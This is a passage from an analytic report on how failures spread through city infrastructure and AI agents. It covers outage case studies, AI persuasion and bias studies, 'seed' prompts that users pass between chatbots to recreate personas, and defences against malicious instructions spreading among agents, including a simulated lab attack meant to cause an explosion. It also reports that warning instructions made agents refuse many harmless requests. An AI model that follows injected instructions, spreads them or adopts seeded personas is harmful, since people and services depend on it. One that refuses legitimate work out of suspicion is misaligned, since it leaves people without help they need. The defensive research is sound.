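On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. The outage led Waymo's cars in the city to stop.

Waymo (2026) explained what happened next in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car may send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and it then waits for an answer. Some lights were dark from about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal. The remote staff took longer to answer, and some cars stood still at dark intersections.

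Waymo has confirmed that a surge of requests slowed part of its fleet. It does not say how many requests there were, how long the wait was or how many stops resulted. It also does not explain why the surge came at 5 p.m. The sun had just set, which may have made the intersections harder for the cars to assess, but Waymo does not mention this.

A queue of this kind can fail suddenly. Suppose the remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute. Cars hardly wait when 90 requests arrive each minute, but at 120 the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, a new request has 600 ahead of it and waits six minutes. Waymo told city officials that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*. Waymo acknowledged in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced the confirmation checks early in its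 deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

Stanford CIS noted that photographs also showed waiting robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have to free one car before they could move the next. This was the closest the event came to a failure spreading from car to car, and it happened because the stopped cars took up road space that others needed.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car. A summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice the number of cars there. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in about 63 cases. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

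The consequences were still serious for a few people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, counts 42 incidents that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and one public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency believes its records miss many incidents because staff were too busy to write them down.

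Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times to get the cars moved. They spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. Waymo's shortage of staff thus took up dispatchers' time on a day when they received over 40 percent more emergency calls than average.

Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and parked its cars or called them back to its depots. The disruption continued after that, with most of the reports to the city coming between 6 and 8 p.m. Waymo resumed service the next day, except in places that still had no power.

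Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the regulator questioned Waymo at a conference on 9 January. Waymo at first treated the number of stops as confidential, then released it three weeks later. The detailed accounts come from Waymo, which argued that the event called for no new safety rules, and the city, which asked for compulsory emergency plans. Both had something at stake, and neither account is a finding by the regulator. The most independent judgement comes from Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

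The San Francisco outage was a cascade. The power failure turned off the traffic lights, which created more work for the remote staff, and delays in getting their help held up cars, buses and an ambulance. The cars' shared design made the cascade worse, because they all asked the same small group of people for help.

### The CrowdStrike update, July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to Windows computers that ran Falcon, its program for detecting intruders. According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, the new file called for 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of the list. Falcon runs in the most privileged part of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike's checking software should have rejected the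 file, but a flaw in that software let it through.

CrowdStrike's automatic update system distributed the file. The company released new versions of the program in stages, but it sent data files of this type to all customers at once so that their computers could recognise new attacks quickly. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then, fewer than one percent of all Windows machines.

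A worm starting from one computer would have had to double its reach every 3.4 minutes to hit as many machines in that time. CrowdStrike already had a direct connection to every machine, so the update did not have to spread from one to another.

The fault affected computers at airlines, hospitals and city governments, among others. The mayor of Portland, Oregon, declared an emergency after it reached the city's servers and emergency communications. Computers running Mac or Linux were not affected, so a dispatch centre with a backup on either system could have kept working.

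Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but it did not repair the rest. Many could not stay on long enough to download a correction, so a person had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file. The fault spread in little more than an hour but took ten days to clear, with CrowdStrike reporting about 99 percent of its Windows installations back online by 29 July. The outage began as a shared fault, then cascaded wherever an airline or a hospital could not work without the computers.

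### The Cloudflare outage, November 2025

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025, this time involving a machine-learning model. The model scores how likely each request to a website is to come from a bot, using a file that lists which features of the request to examine.

In its published account, Cloudflare traces the failure to a change in a database's access permissions. After the change, the query that produced the file returned duplicate entries, and the file doubled in size. The software that loaded it had a fixed limit of 200 features, well above the 60 or so in normal use. The file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed instead of using an older copy.

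Cloudflare produced a new file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network, because bots change their methods quickly. At first, only part of the database had the new permissions, so some files were good and others bad, and the network failed, recovered and failed again. The timing of the failures was misleading, as with a faulty update sent out in batches, and engineers lost time because they initially suspected an attack.

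Serious errors began at about 11:20 a.m. UTC. Many users lost access to services including ChatGPT and the social network X, and the public transport operator New Jersey Transit warned that its website might be slow or unreachable. Engineers stopped the production of new files, replaced the bad one with an earlier version and had most traffic flowing again by 2:30 p.m. The last problems ended at 5:06 p.m.

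For most users, the program around the model crashed, so the failure was not a bad judgement by the model. But some customers were on an older version of the software, which kept running and gave every visitor a zero instead of computing proper scores. Low scores mark likely bots, so any of these customers that blocked bots would have turned real people away. A city that put its benefits website behind such a filter might see no outage on its monitors while residents could not get in.

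This was a shared fault, too. The file did travel through the network, but each server received it from Cloudflare and none infected another.

### The Iberian blackout, April 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power to nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal. In its factual report of October 2025, an expert panel appointed by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, described the blackout as the first known in Europe to result from a cascade of excessive voltage.

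The initial cause is harder to identify than in the software cases. Twice in the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage on the grid swung back and forth. Operators damped the swings by reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France, but these steps also raised the voltage. Many solar and wind plants were not set to adjust to the voltage, so they did little to bring it down.

Protective equipment then spread the failure. Generators disconnect when the voltage is too high, to avoid damage. If a generator was helping to hold the voltage down, disconnecting it raises the voltage for the rest, and more of them disconnect. The first large loss came at 12:32:57, when a transformer near Granada tripped. Plants in several provinces followed, and Spain lost more than two gigawatts of generation in about 20 seconds. The lines to France disconnected at 12:33:21, and three seconds later the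 Spanish and Portuguese grids had collapsed.

In 2003, nearly half an hour passed between the first line failure and the separation of Italy's grid. This time the sequence took 27 seconds, too little time for anyone to make a phone call. Automatic load shedding worked as designed but did not save the grid. Disconnecting customers helps when there is too little generation, but it also reduces the load on power lines, which tends to raise the voltage. Load shedding was therefore of little use against this kind of cascade, which the simulations of hijacked appliances had not covered.

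In the cities, underground trains and traffic lights stopped, and mobile networks failed in many places as their batteries ran down. The outage stayed within Spain and Portugal, apart from a brief disturbance in south-western France, because automatic equipment disconnected the peninsula from the rest of the European grid. Operators then restarted the grid with hydroelectric plants and with power from France and Morocco. Portugal restored its transmission grid shortly after midnight, and Spain by about 4 a.m. The whole blackout was a cascade, and no AI system is known to have contributed to it.

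### Data centres in Virginia, July 2024

AI models run in data centres, which can disturb the grid that supplies them. On 10 July 2024, a failed surge arrester, a device that protects against lightning, caused a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia, where data centres are unusually concentrated. NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for North America's grids, reviewed the event in January 2025.

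Automatic equipment tried several times to restore the line, because most such faults clear by themselves. This one did not, and each attempt caused another short drop in voltage, so the area had six drops in 82 seconds.

Data centres have backup power that takes over when the grid supply drops. Many of the backup systems also count these disturbances, and after three within a minute they switch the building to its own power until someone switches it back. A single drop would have had little effect, but six in quick succession took about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand off the grid. That is close to the output of a large power station, and the utility had not disconnected any of it.

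Two protective measures, each sensible alone, had combined to cause the loss. When a grid suddenly loses demand, its frequency and voltage rise. The frequency reached only 60.047 hertz, because Virginia belongs to a grid that covers most of eastern North America and can absorb a change of that size. Operators switched off equipment that had been supporting the voltage, and data-centre staff later reconnected their buildings by hand. The computers could keep running on backup power throughout, so the danger was to the grid rather than to people using an AI service.

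The line fault started the event, but the data centres disconnected from the grid together because their backup systems followed similar rules, so it was mainly a shared fault. NERC was concerned that a larger group of data centres disconnecting at once could one day cause a cascade, and more data centres have been built since.

### Speed and reach

No infection passed from one AI system to another in any of these six cases. Six well-known outages cannot show that such infections are rare, and five of them happened before 2026, when agents were less common in city services. But they show that a city service can fail quickly and widely without any contagion.

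The speed depended on what carried the failure. Electrical protection acts in fractions of a second, and it brought down two countries' grids in less than half a minute. Software updates spread failures in minutes. In San Francisco, the failure spread through a queue of requests to human staff and took about five hours to become serious. Waymo could have used that time, since it knew that traffic lights were dark long before the queue grew. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests.

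Contagion can spread as fast as a shared fault. David Moore and colleagues found that the number of machines infected by Slammer, a 2003 computer worm, doubled every 8.5 seconds in its first minute. Slammer spread that fast because it could infect a machine with one small message. AI agents take longer to read and act on a message, so operators would probably have more time to respond to an infection among them than to another faulty update like CrowdStrike's.

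How far each failure spread depended on what the affected units had in common, and hardly at all on distance. CrowdStrike's file reached Windows computers around the world in minutes but did not affect Macs, even in the same office. Apollo Go also served other Chinese cities, but reports of stopped cars came only from Wuhan. A city could estimate its exposure to this kind of failure by using its contracts to list which services depend on the same update, server or support team.

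Safety measures also contributed to nearly every case. Security software crashed the computers, a bot filter blocked the websites, and protective equipment disconnected the generators and the data centres. Waymo's cars stopped to check that it was safe to go, and Baidu's may have stopped because their programming treats standing still as the least dangerous choice. Each of these responses is reasonable for one car or one generator, but they caused trouble when hundreds or millions of units responded in the same way at the same time.

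| Event | Seed | What carried the failure | Reach and speed | What ended it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan, 2026 | Disputed: lost contact with the cloud or an engineers' order | The cars' link to Baidu's servers | About 80 to 200 cars in one evening | Police and staff went to the cars | Shared fault |
| San Francisco, 2025 | Substation fire | Dark traffic lights and a queue for remote staff | 1,593 stops by 829 cars, mostly serious after five hours | Waymo suspended service and recalled its cars | Cascade |
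| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty data file | Automatic updates | 8.5 million computers in 78 minutes | Withdrawal of the file, then repairs by hand | Shared fault |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | Change to database permissions | A file sent to the whole network every five minutes | Many major websites, within minutes | Return to an earlier file | Shared fault |
| Iberia, 2025 | Voltage swings and poor voltage control | Generators disconnecting to protect themselves | Two countries in 27 seconds | Separation from France, then a restart | Cascade |
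| Virginia, 2024 | Failed surge arrester | Repeated voltage drops and similar backup settings | 1,500 megawatts of demand in about 82 seconds | Operators lowered the voltage and staff reconnected | Mainly shared fault |

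## Spread through people

People can connect systems that have no data link between them. A resident may paste a chatbot's advice into a complaint form, forward a false warning to friends, or charge a car at a particular hour because a message said electricity would be cheap. How far a failure spreads this way depends partly on whether people act on the first message or wait to hear the same thing from someone else.

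### One source or several

Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, call a contagion simple if contact with one source can be enough to pass it on, as with a cold or a football score. In a complex contagion, people act only after contact with at least two sources. The distinction depends on the number of sources, not the number of messages. If each message from one friend has a 10 percent chance of persuading someone, ten messages have about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰), but the contagion is still simple because one friend can be enough. In a complex contagion, even a hundred messages from that friend would have no effect on their own.

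Centola and Macy give four reasons why people might wait for a second source. An action may be worthwhile only if others join in, a claim may be hard to believe from one person, a behaviour may seem unacceptable until others adopt it, or excitement may build only in a crowd. A resident might therefore forward a rumour about contaminated water at once but leave home only after several neighbours have left.

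The two kinds of contagion spread best through different networks. One acquaintance across town can bring a cold or a piece of news to a new neighbourhood, but a complex contagion needs several ties between the same two groups so that someone in the second group hears from at least two sources.

*The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010) tested how the structure of a network affects the spread of a behavior, using 1,528 volunteers in an online health community. Each volunteer had six or eight anonymous "health buddies". Whenever someone registered for a health forum, that person's buddies got an email. Half of the networks were clustered, meaning that a volunteer's buddies were often also each other's buddies, and the other half had random ties. Registration reached 54 percent of people in the clustered networks and 38 percent in the random ones, and it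 spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. A second email, prompted by a different buddy, made people significantly more likely to register, and a third had a smaller effect.

Registering was not a strictly complex contagion, though. Each outbreak began with one person, so the first people to follow had heard from only one source. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) argues that if people sometimes act on fewer signals than they usually need, long-distance ties speed up the spread after all. *Complex contagions* (2022) adds that social media can connect distant groups through many ties at once. A city therefore can't rely on people's desire for confirmation to keep a rumour in one neighbourhood.

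AI can also make a rumour seem better confirmed than it is. One program can run several accounts that appear to be different people. A resident who checks a rumour with two chatbots may count them as two independent sources, although different models often make the same mistakes.

### Biases that people learn from an AI

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether people absorb an AI's errors. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time.

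The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 judgements. It answered "more sad" for 65 percent of new sets. When the training answers are inconsistent, a model can improve its predictions by favouring the more common answer. In an extreme version, the researchers trained the model on random answers, 53 percent of which were "more sad", and it answered "more sad" every time.

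Another 50 people did the task alongside the biased model. On each of 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the model's and could then change theirs. In other versions, people took the model's place, or participants were misled about whether they were dealing with an AI or a person. The table shows how often participants answered "more sad" before they saw the other answer.

| Source of the other answers | What participants believed | First block of trials | Last block of trials |
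|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | A person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | A person | No significant change | No significant change |

Participants had learned the AI's bias. They could not have copied its response, because they had not yet seen it. The AI's more consistent errors and the belief that it was an AI both contributed to the effect.

The effect also appeared with Stable Diffusion, an image generator of a kind sold commercially. When asked for pictures of financial managers, it produced white men 85 percent of the time. After seeing such pictures, participants asked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager chose the white man 38 percent of the time, up from 32 percent. The rate did not rise among people who looked at abstract patterns instead.

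In a task that involved estimating the movement of dots, an accurate AI reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Participants thought the accurate AI had influenced them more than a biased one, although the two had influenced them equally. City staff who work with a faulty tool may therefore not notice that their judgement has shifted.

Glickman and Sharot did not test whether the learned bias lasts. Their main experiment also completed the loop only once, from people to a model and then to other people. The bias was 3 percentage points at first and averaged about 6 in the final group, but they did not train a second model on that group's answers. A city could take that next step if staff who use a biased screening tool also label the cases used to train its replacement.

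### AI as a persuader

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on deliberate persuasion, with 6,923 participants in total. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI moved ratings by about 13 points, elite debaters (four of them world champions) by 8.3, professional canvassers by 6.9, and ordinary people by 4.7. After hours of coaching that included practice against the AI, the debaters moved ratings by 9.7 points.

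The AI seems to have had an advantage because it supplied more information. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. How much participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. If a city's chatbot confidently gave residents wrong information, the city could not rely on them to filter it out before passing it on.

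In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. This shows that an AI can change what people do as well as what they say they think, although the cost to participants was small.

Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinions had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the AI had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. This fading is reassuring about slow changes in opinion, but it would help little with a false evacuation notice, which could cause harm within an hour.

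The participants were paid, and their conversations about policy typically lasted 14 minutes. Residents might close the window much sooner. Hackenburg and colleagues also measured only whether the AI persuaded people, not whether those people then persuaded others, so their results cannot be used to calculate a reproduction number.

### A false discount in London

*How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city’s power grid* (Raman, AlShebli and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who sends Londoners a fake notice of cheap electricity during the evening peak, without needing access to any machine on the grid. Some recipients move their consumption into that period, especially by charging electric cars, and some forward the notice to friends. The extra demand overloads local power lines, which then disconnect, and every home further along them loses power.

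A simplified example shows how a minority of residents can cause an outage. Suppose a line supplies 100 homes that together draw 200 kilowatts at the peak, and the line disconnects above 220. One home in five has an electric car. If 17 homes act on the notice, on average 3.4 of them have a car to charge. At seven kilowatts per car, demand rises by about 24 kilowatts to 224, and all 100 homes lose power, including the 83 that ignored the notice.

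To estimate how many people would act, Raman and colleagues showed 5,124 people a message offering half-price electricity from 8 to 10 p.m. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to change their electricity use and to forward the message. Because people may overstate such intentions, the researchers converted the ratings to probabilities in three ways. A rating of 5 became a 50 percent chance under the most generous, 25 percent under the middle one and 12.5 percent under the strictest.

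The researchers then simulated social networks of a million people. The attacker reached 10, 20 or 30 percent of them directly, and each recipient considered forwarding the notice to one, two or three friends. Depending on these assumptions, between 3.2 and 26.8 percent of the population acted on it.

The simulation allowed only one round of forwarding. Raman and colleagues based this limit on a study of a billion cases of online sharing, most of which ended with the original broadcast or after one further step. The London scenario is therefore mainly a broadcast that starts a cascade, with a little person-to-person spread in between. An attacker who could reach enough people directly would not need anyone to forward the message.

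| Residents who act on the notice | Homes with an electric car | Spare capacity on each line | Residents who lose power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4% | 15% | 10% | 5.6% |
| 26.8% | 15% | 10% | 100% |
| 17% | 20% | 10% | 35.4% |
| 17% | 20% | 15% | 5.9% |
| 17% | 20% | 20% | 1.4% |

The first two rows both assume that the attacker directly reaches 30 percent of residents, but either a few neighbourhoods or the whole city loses power, depending on how the researchers interpret the survey and model the forwarding. Spare capacity matters just as much. In the last three rows, doubling it from 10 to 20 percent reduces the outage from over a third of residents to about one in 70.

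Nobody outside the industry knows how close London's lines are to these limits. The real network map is not public, so Raman and colleagues built their own by assuming that power lines follow the roads. They also left out any response by the electricity company. They argue that starting more power stations would not help, because the lines are the bottleneck. Automatic load shedding might not react, because a local line can overload while the grid's frequency is normal. But a public warning could stop many people from acting on the fake notice if officials spotted it in time.

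This model does not include AI. An AI could write the notices, or a city's own assistant could send a wrong one by mistake. Residents might trust the assistant's notice more because it would come through the official channel.

### Personas that users pass on

The best-documented cases of people carrying something from one AI to another are in Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). Lopez looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, and recorded 115 cases in which users believed they had "awakened" a personality in their chatbot. Many of these personas wrote mystical texts about spirals and consciousness, which users posted for them along with "seed" prompts meant to produce a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few of the seeds, and about half worked at least some of the time.

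This cycle resembles the one in the mind-virus experiments, except that a person passes the persona from one AI to another. According to Lopez, the chatbot often helped the user set up the persona on another company's AI. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes users who pasted AI-written text to one another's accounts so that two AIs could converse. A commenter on Lopez's post reported recreating the same persona on Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, but said that several of OpenAI's reasoning models soon dropped it. This is one person's account, but it suggests that a user can carry a persona between systems that share neither a network nor a supplier.

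As with OpenAI's agents, a shared cause may explain much of what looks like contagion. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden increase at the start of April, which he suspects was caused by an update to GPT-4o on 27 March. The great majority of cases began with that model, often without a seed. If the update made the same persona appear in thousands of separate conversations, that would be a shared fault. The seeds would then add some contagion, but nobody has counted how many new cases each one caused.

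Lopez guesses that there were between 2,000 and a few tens of thousands of cases in all. The sample includes only people who posted publicly, so it provides little evidence about users who lost interest or kept the persona to themselves. Other commenters objected that Lopez had not shown that most cases were harmful, and that calling the personas "parasites" attributes aims to a program that mostly reflects what users bring to it. Some users may have thought they were helping a being in need. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, finds the comparison with parasites useful but acknowledges important differences.

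### Delusions and their causes

A few of Lopez's cases involved a break with reality. The commenter who moved the persona between chatbots described an episode from April to late June 2025 with grandiose delusions, unusual energy and little appetite. Another commenter called this textbook mania. The episode also involved a lack of sleep, which can bring on mania by itself. Lopez agreed that "mania" seemed closer than "psychosis" and wanted a psychiatrist's opinion.

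It is hard to tell whether a chatbot caused such an episode, made it worse or only gave it a subject. Population studies typically find about 25 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year, so 500 million chatbot users would have about 125,000 new cases a year even if chatbots had no effect. Someone who is becoming manic may also talk to a chatbot all night because of the illness. This can explain why some heavy users have delusions, but not why so many of Lopez's cases began within weeks of one another and shared the same imagery.

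The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots could fuel delusions in people already prone to psychosis. One plausible mechanism is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. The mental health article *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites a 2026 experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic answers made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, and more trusting of the AI. The experiment supports the idea that a chatbot's agreement can entrench a person's view, but it does not show that such agreement can cause delusions.

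### Brain implants

Taken literally, "networked minds" would require signals to pass from one brain to another. Experimental implants from companies such as Neuralink and Synchron record brain activity, which a computer translates into cursor movements or text. Cochlear implants and the deep-brain stimulators that treat Parkinson's disease instead deliver electrical pulses, and some epilepsy implants both record and stimulate. In 2018, Eduard Marin and colleagues showed that a widely used neurostimulator exchanged radio messages without encryption or any check on the sender, so a nearby attacker could potentially interfere with a patient's treatment. The harm would not spread from that patient to others. Researchers have linked brains directly only in laboratory demonstrations. In BrainNet, an experiment published in 2019, scalp electrodes read two people's yes-or-no decisions about a Tetris-like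 game, and magnetic pulses conveyed each answer to a third person as a flash of light or no flash.

### Which links have evidence

A failure that travels through people has to cross several links, and researchers have studied most of them separately.

| Link | Best evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI to person | Learned bias, changed opinions and larger donations | Experiments |
| Person to person | Registrations for a health forum, with no AI involved | Experiment |
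| Person to AI | A model trained on biased judgements; personas started with copied prompts | Experiment and case reports |
| AI to person to AI | Users who move personas between chatbots | Case reports |
| Person to infrastructure | False electricity discounts in London | Survey and simulation |
| AI to person to infrastructure | None in the studies covered here | – |

The last chain has a close precedent in ordinary software, the traffic jam caused by Placer County's faulty juror system. The residents had every reason to obey an official summons, so nobody had to persuade them or get them to pass anything on. A city AI that sent thousands of people a wrong instruction could cause the same kind of cascade without any contagion.

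Combining these results into one estimate would be misleading. People in the persuasion experiments had long conversations, while those in the London model received a single text message. Lopez's users spent weeks with their chatbots and spread personas, not instructions to a city system. To test the missing link between these results safely, researchers could have an AI give volunteers a harmless false instruction and record how many follow it, forward it or enter it into a second AI.

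## Containing spread between agents and devices

In the worked example from the epidemic model, R0 was 1.6 (four handoffs an hour × a 0.2 chance of adoption × two hours until operators stop the agent). Defences against contagion work by lowering at least one of these three factors: contacts per hour, the chance of adoption per contact, or the time until recovery.

R0 falls below 1 if agents send fewer than 2.5 handoffs an hour, adopt fewer than one plan in eight, or stay infected for less than 75 minutes, with the other two factors unchanged. Smaller improvements in more than one factor can together have the same effect.

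| Measure | Handoffs per hour | Chance of adoption | Hours until stopped | R0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Rate limit | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Warning or filter | 4 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Faster detection | 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| All three quantities cut by 15% | 3.4 | 0.17 | 1.7 | 0.98 |

The containment in the last row is barely enough to stop the spread. Among a very large number of agents, an outbreak that starts with one infected agent would still reach about 57 cases on average, compared with five when R0 is 0.8.

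### Fewer contacts

Segmentation divides a network so that a failure in one part cannot reach the rest. If a city splits 40 agents into five groups of eight with no links between the groups, an outbreak that starts in one group can reach at most eight agents, even if R0 within the group is above 1. Using separate networks for separate tasks has the same effect. Administrators have to test the separation, however, because the audit of test environments found a hidden path between containers that were supposed to be isolated.

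Under the principle of least privilege, each agent gets only the tools and permissions that its task requires. A permit agent that can reply to applicants but not write to other departments can be infected by a malicious instruction without passing it on to those departments.

In the model by Niu and colleagues, removing some of an agent's partners does not lower R0 if the agent sends the same total number of messages to the remaining partners. A rate limit works better in this case because it reduces that total.

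A rate limit stops an outbreak only if someone also removes the infected machines. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) discusses limiting how fast each computer can contact new ones. Such a limit could slow a worm up to tenfold, but infections would still grow exponentially if infected computers stayed online. In the worked example, where operators stop each agent after two hours, cutting handoffs tenfold would reduce R0 to 0.16.

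### Firewalls among wireless devices

Many lamps, cameras and sensors are too simple to run security software. *Safeguarding the IoT from Malware Epidemics* (Zhaikhan, Kishk and colleagues, 2020) calculates how many wireless firewalls would keep a worm from spreading through such devices across a large area. Each firewall is a more powerful device, such as an access point, that checks the software reaching every device within its range. Protected devices can't catch the worm or pass it on, so a large outbreak requires a connected cluster of unprotected devices that spans the area.

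If F is the range of a firewall and D is the range of an ordinary device, with F at least as large as D, no such cluster exists once the number of firewalls per unit of area reaches

1.44 / (4F² − D²).

The earlier estimate of how many smart lamps a worm needs to cross a city also uses the constant 1.44. The formula subtracts D² because a worm can jump across a narrow protected strip from one unprotected device to another.

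If devices have a range of 100 metres, 48 firewalls per square kilometre are enough to contain an infection when the firewalls have the same range, and about ten are enough when their range is 200 metres. For a city of 100 square kilometres, that is 4,800 or 960 firewalls. This holds however many devices the city has, because the protected zones join up and surround any infection. A simpler proof in the same paper gives a much higher figure of 3.65/D², where D is the device range in kilometres, or 365 firewalls per square kilometre in this example.

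At the density given by the main formula, the firewalls protect between 67 and 78 percent of devices. The rest can still infect their neighbours, so the result rules out a city-wide outbreak but not a local one. The formula's constant is an approximation, and using its proven upper limit of 3.37 instead would raise the protected share to between 92 and 97 percent.

Zhaikhan and colleagues assume that devices and firewalls are scattered at random, that all devices have the same range, and that attackers never compromise a firewall. Real devices cluster in buildings, and a city would probably place its firewalls deliberately, so the true number could be higher or lower. The formula does not apply to AI agents that communicate over the internet.

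### Lower adoption and the loss of cooperation

One way to lower adoption is to warn the agents, as in the mind-virus experiments, but a suspicious agent may also refuse legitimate requests.

Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured both effects in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. Once the agents had begun their normal work, the researchers sent one of them an instruction to cause an explosion. To study how the instruction spread, they never sent it first to the project manager or the agent that operated the laboratory robot. They counted a simulation as a failure if any agent ordered the robot to carry out the dangerous reaction.

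The researchers tested four defences, each applied to all seven agents. Two were instructions. The passive one told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the active one also told them to work against the spread of malicious ones. The other two, which the researchers call vaccines, were false memories of having handled a malicious request safely. In the passive vaccine, the agent refused the request, and in the active one it also messaged other agents to counter the spread. The false memories involved unrelated requests, such as sending the laboratory's microscope to a stranger's address.

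The researchers ran 36 simulations for each defence with each of five OpenAI models, using 12 versions of the malicious instruction. They tested cooperation separately by giving agents unusual but harmless requests and counting how many the agents followed.

| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Unusual but harmless requests followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
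| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The active vaccine cut explosions from 23.3 to 10 percent of simulations with no measurable loss of cooperation. The instructions prevented slightly fewer explosions, a difference within the margin of error, but they made agents refuse many harmless requests. One version of GPT-4o had no explosions with active instructions, but it followed only 16.7 percent of harmless requests, down from 91.7 percent. This loss of cooperation would matter most in an emergency, when many legitimate requests are unusual.

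The defences also reduced the number of messages that compromised agents sent, by up to 2.8 with GPT-4-turbo. But no defence worked equally well on every model. Both kinds of instruction made GPT-3.5 less safe: the share of runs without an explosion fell from 86.1 percent to 72.2 percent with one and 66.7 percent with the other. The passive vaccine had no effect on GPT-4o mini, which avoided an explosion in half of its runs, while the active vaccine raised that share to 86.1 percent.

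These models date from 2024 or earlier, and Peigné and colleagues acknowledge using simple attacks in a single scenario. They did not measure adoption per message. If the active vaccine reduced adoption by the same proportion as explosions, R0 in the worked example would fall from 1.6 to about 0.7. Adoption might fall by a different proportion, though, because an explosion can depend on several messages.

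### Filters, separation and signatures

A filter lowers adoption by removing malicious messages before an agent reads them. In the worked example, it would have to catch more than 37.5 percent of these messages to bring R0 below 1. The filter would also have to check shared files and databases.

Separating data from instructions deals with the weakness that makes prompt injection possible. In one design, a first model reads residents' emails but has no tools, and it can return only fixed kinds of answer, such as a street name or a complaint category. A second model has the tools but never sees the emails, so it cannot follow an instruction hidden in one. But the second model also cannot respond to anything in an email that does not fit one of the fixed kinds of answer.

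With signed provenance, each message carries a digital signature that shows who sent it and that nobody has altered it since. This stops an outsider from posing as the water department's agent, but if that agent is infected, it can still sign its messages. *Beyond the Sum* (2025) points out that today's certificates and login tokens suit the pace of human work, so a city with thousands of short-lived agents may need a faster way to issue and cancel them.

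### Mixed models

A city can also lower the average adoption rate by running its agents on different language models, so that they don't all share the same faults. Suppose half the agents in the worked example switch to a second model that never adopts the plan. Half of all handoffs then reach agents that reject it, and R0 falls from 1.6 to 0.8.

The benefit shrinks quickly if the second model is also vulnerable. If it adopts the plan with a probability of 0.1, half that of the first model, R0 is 1.2. R0 falls below 1 only if that probability is under 0.05. The AgentWorm attack succeeded in at least 40 percent of trials on each of the five models tested, so changing the supplier may not be enough.

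A city needs more models if a malicious text works every time on one of them. If all agents use the vulnerable model and each infected agent makes eight handoffs, R0 for that text is 8. To bring R0 below 1, the city would need at least nine equally common models, with the other eight fully resistant. Each added model also gives attackers another system to search for weaknesses, so diversity can make small outbreaks more likely but city-wide ones less likely.

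### How fast operators must react

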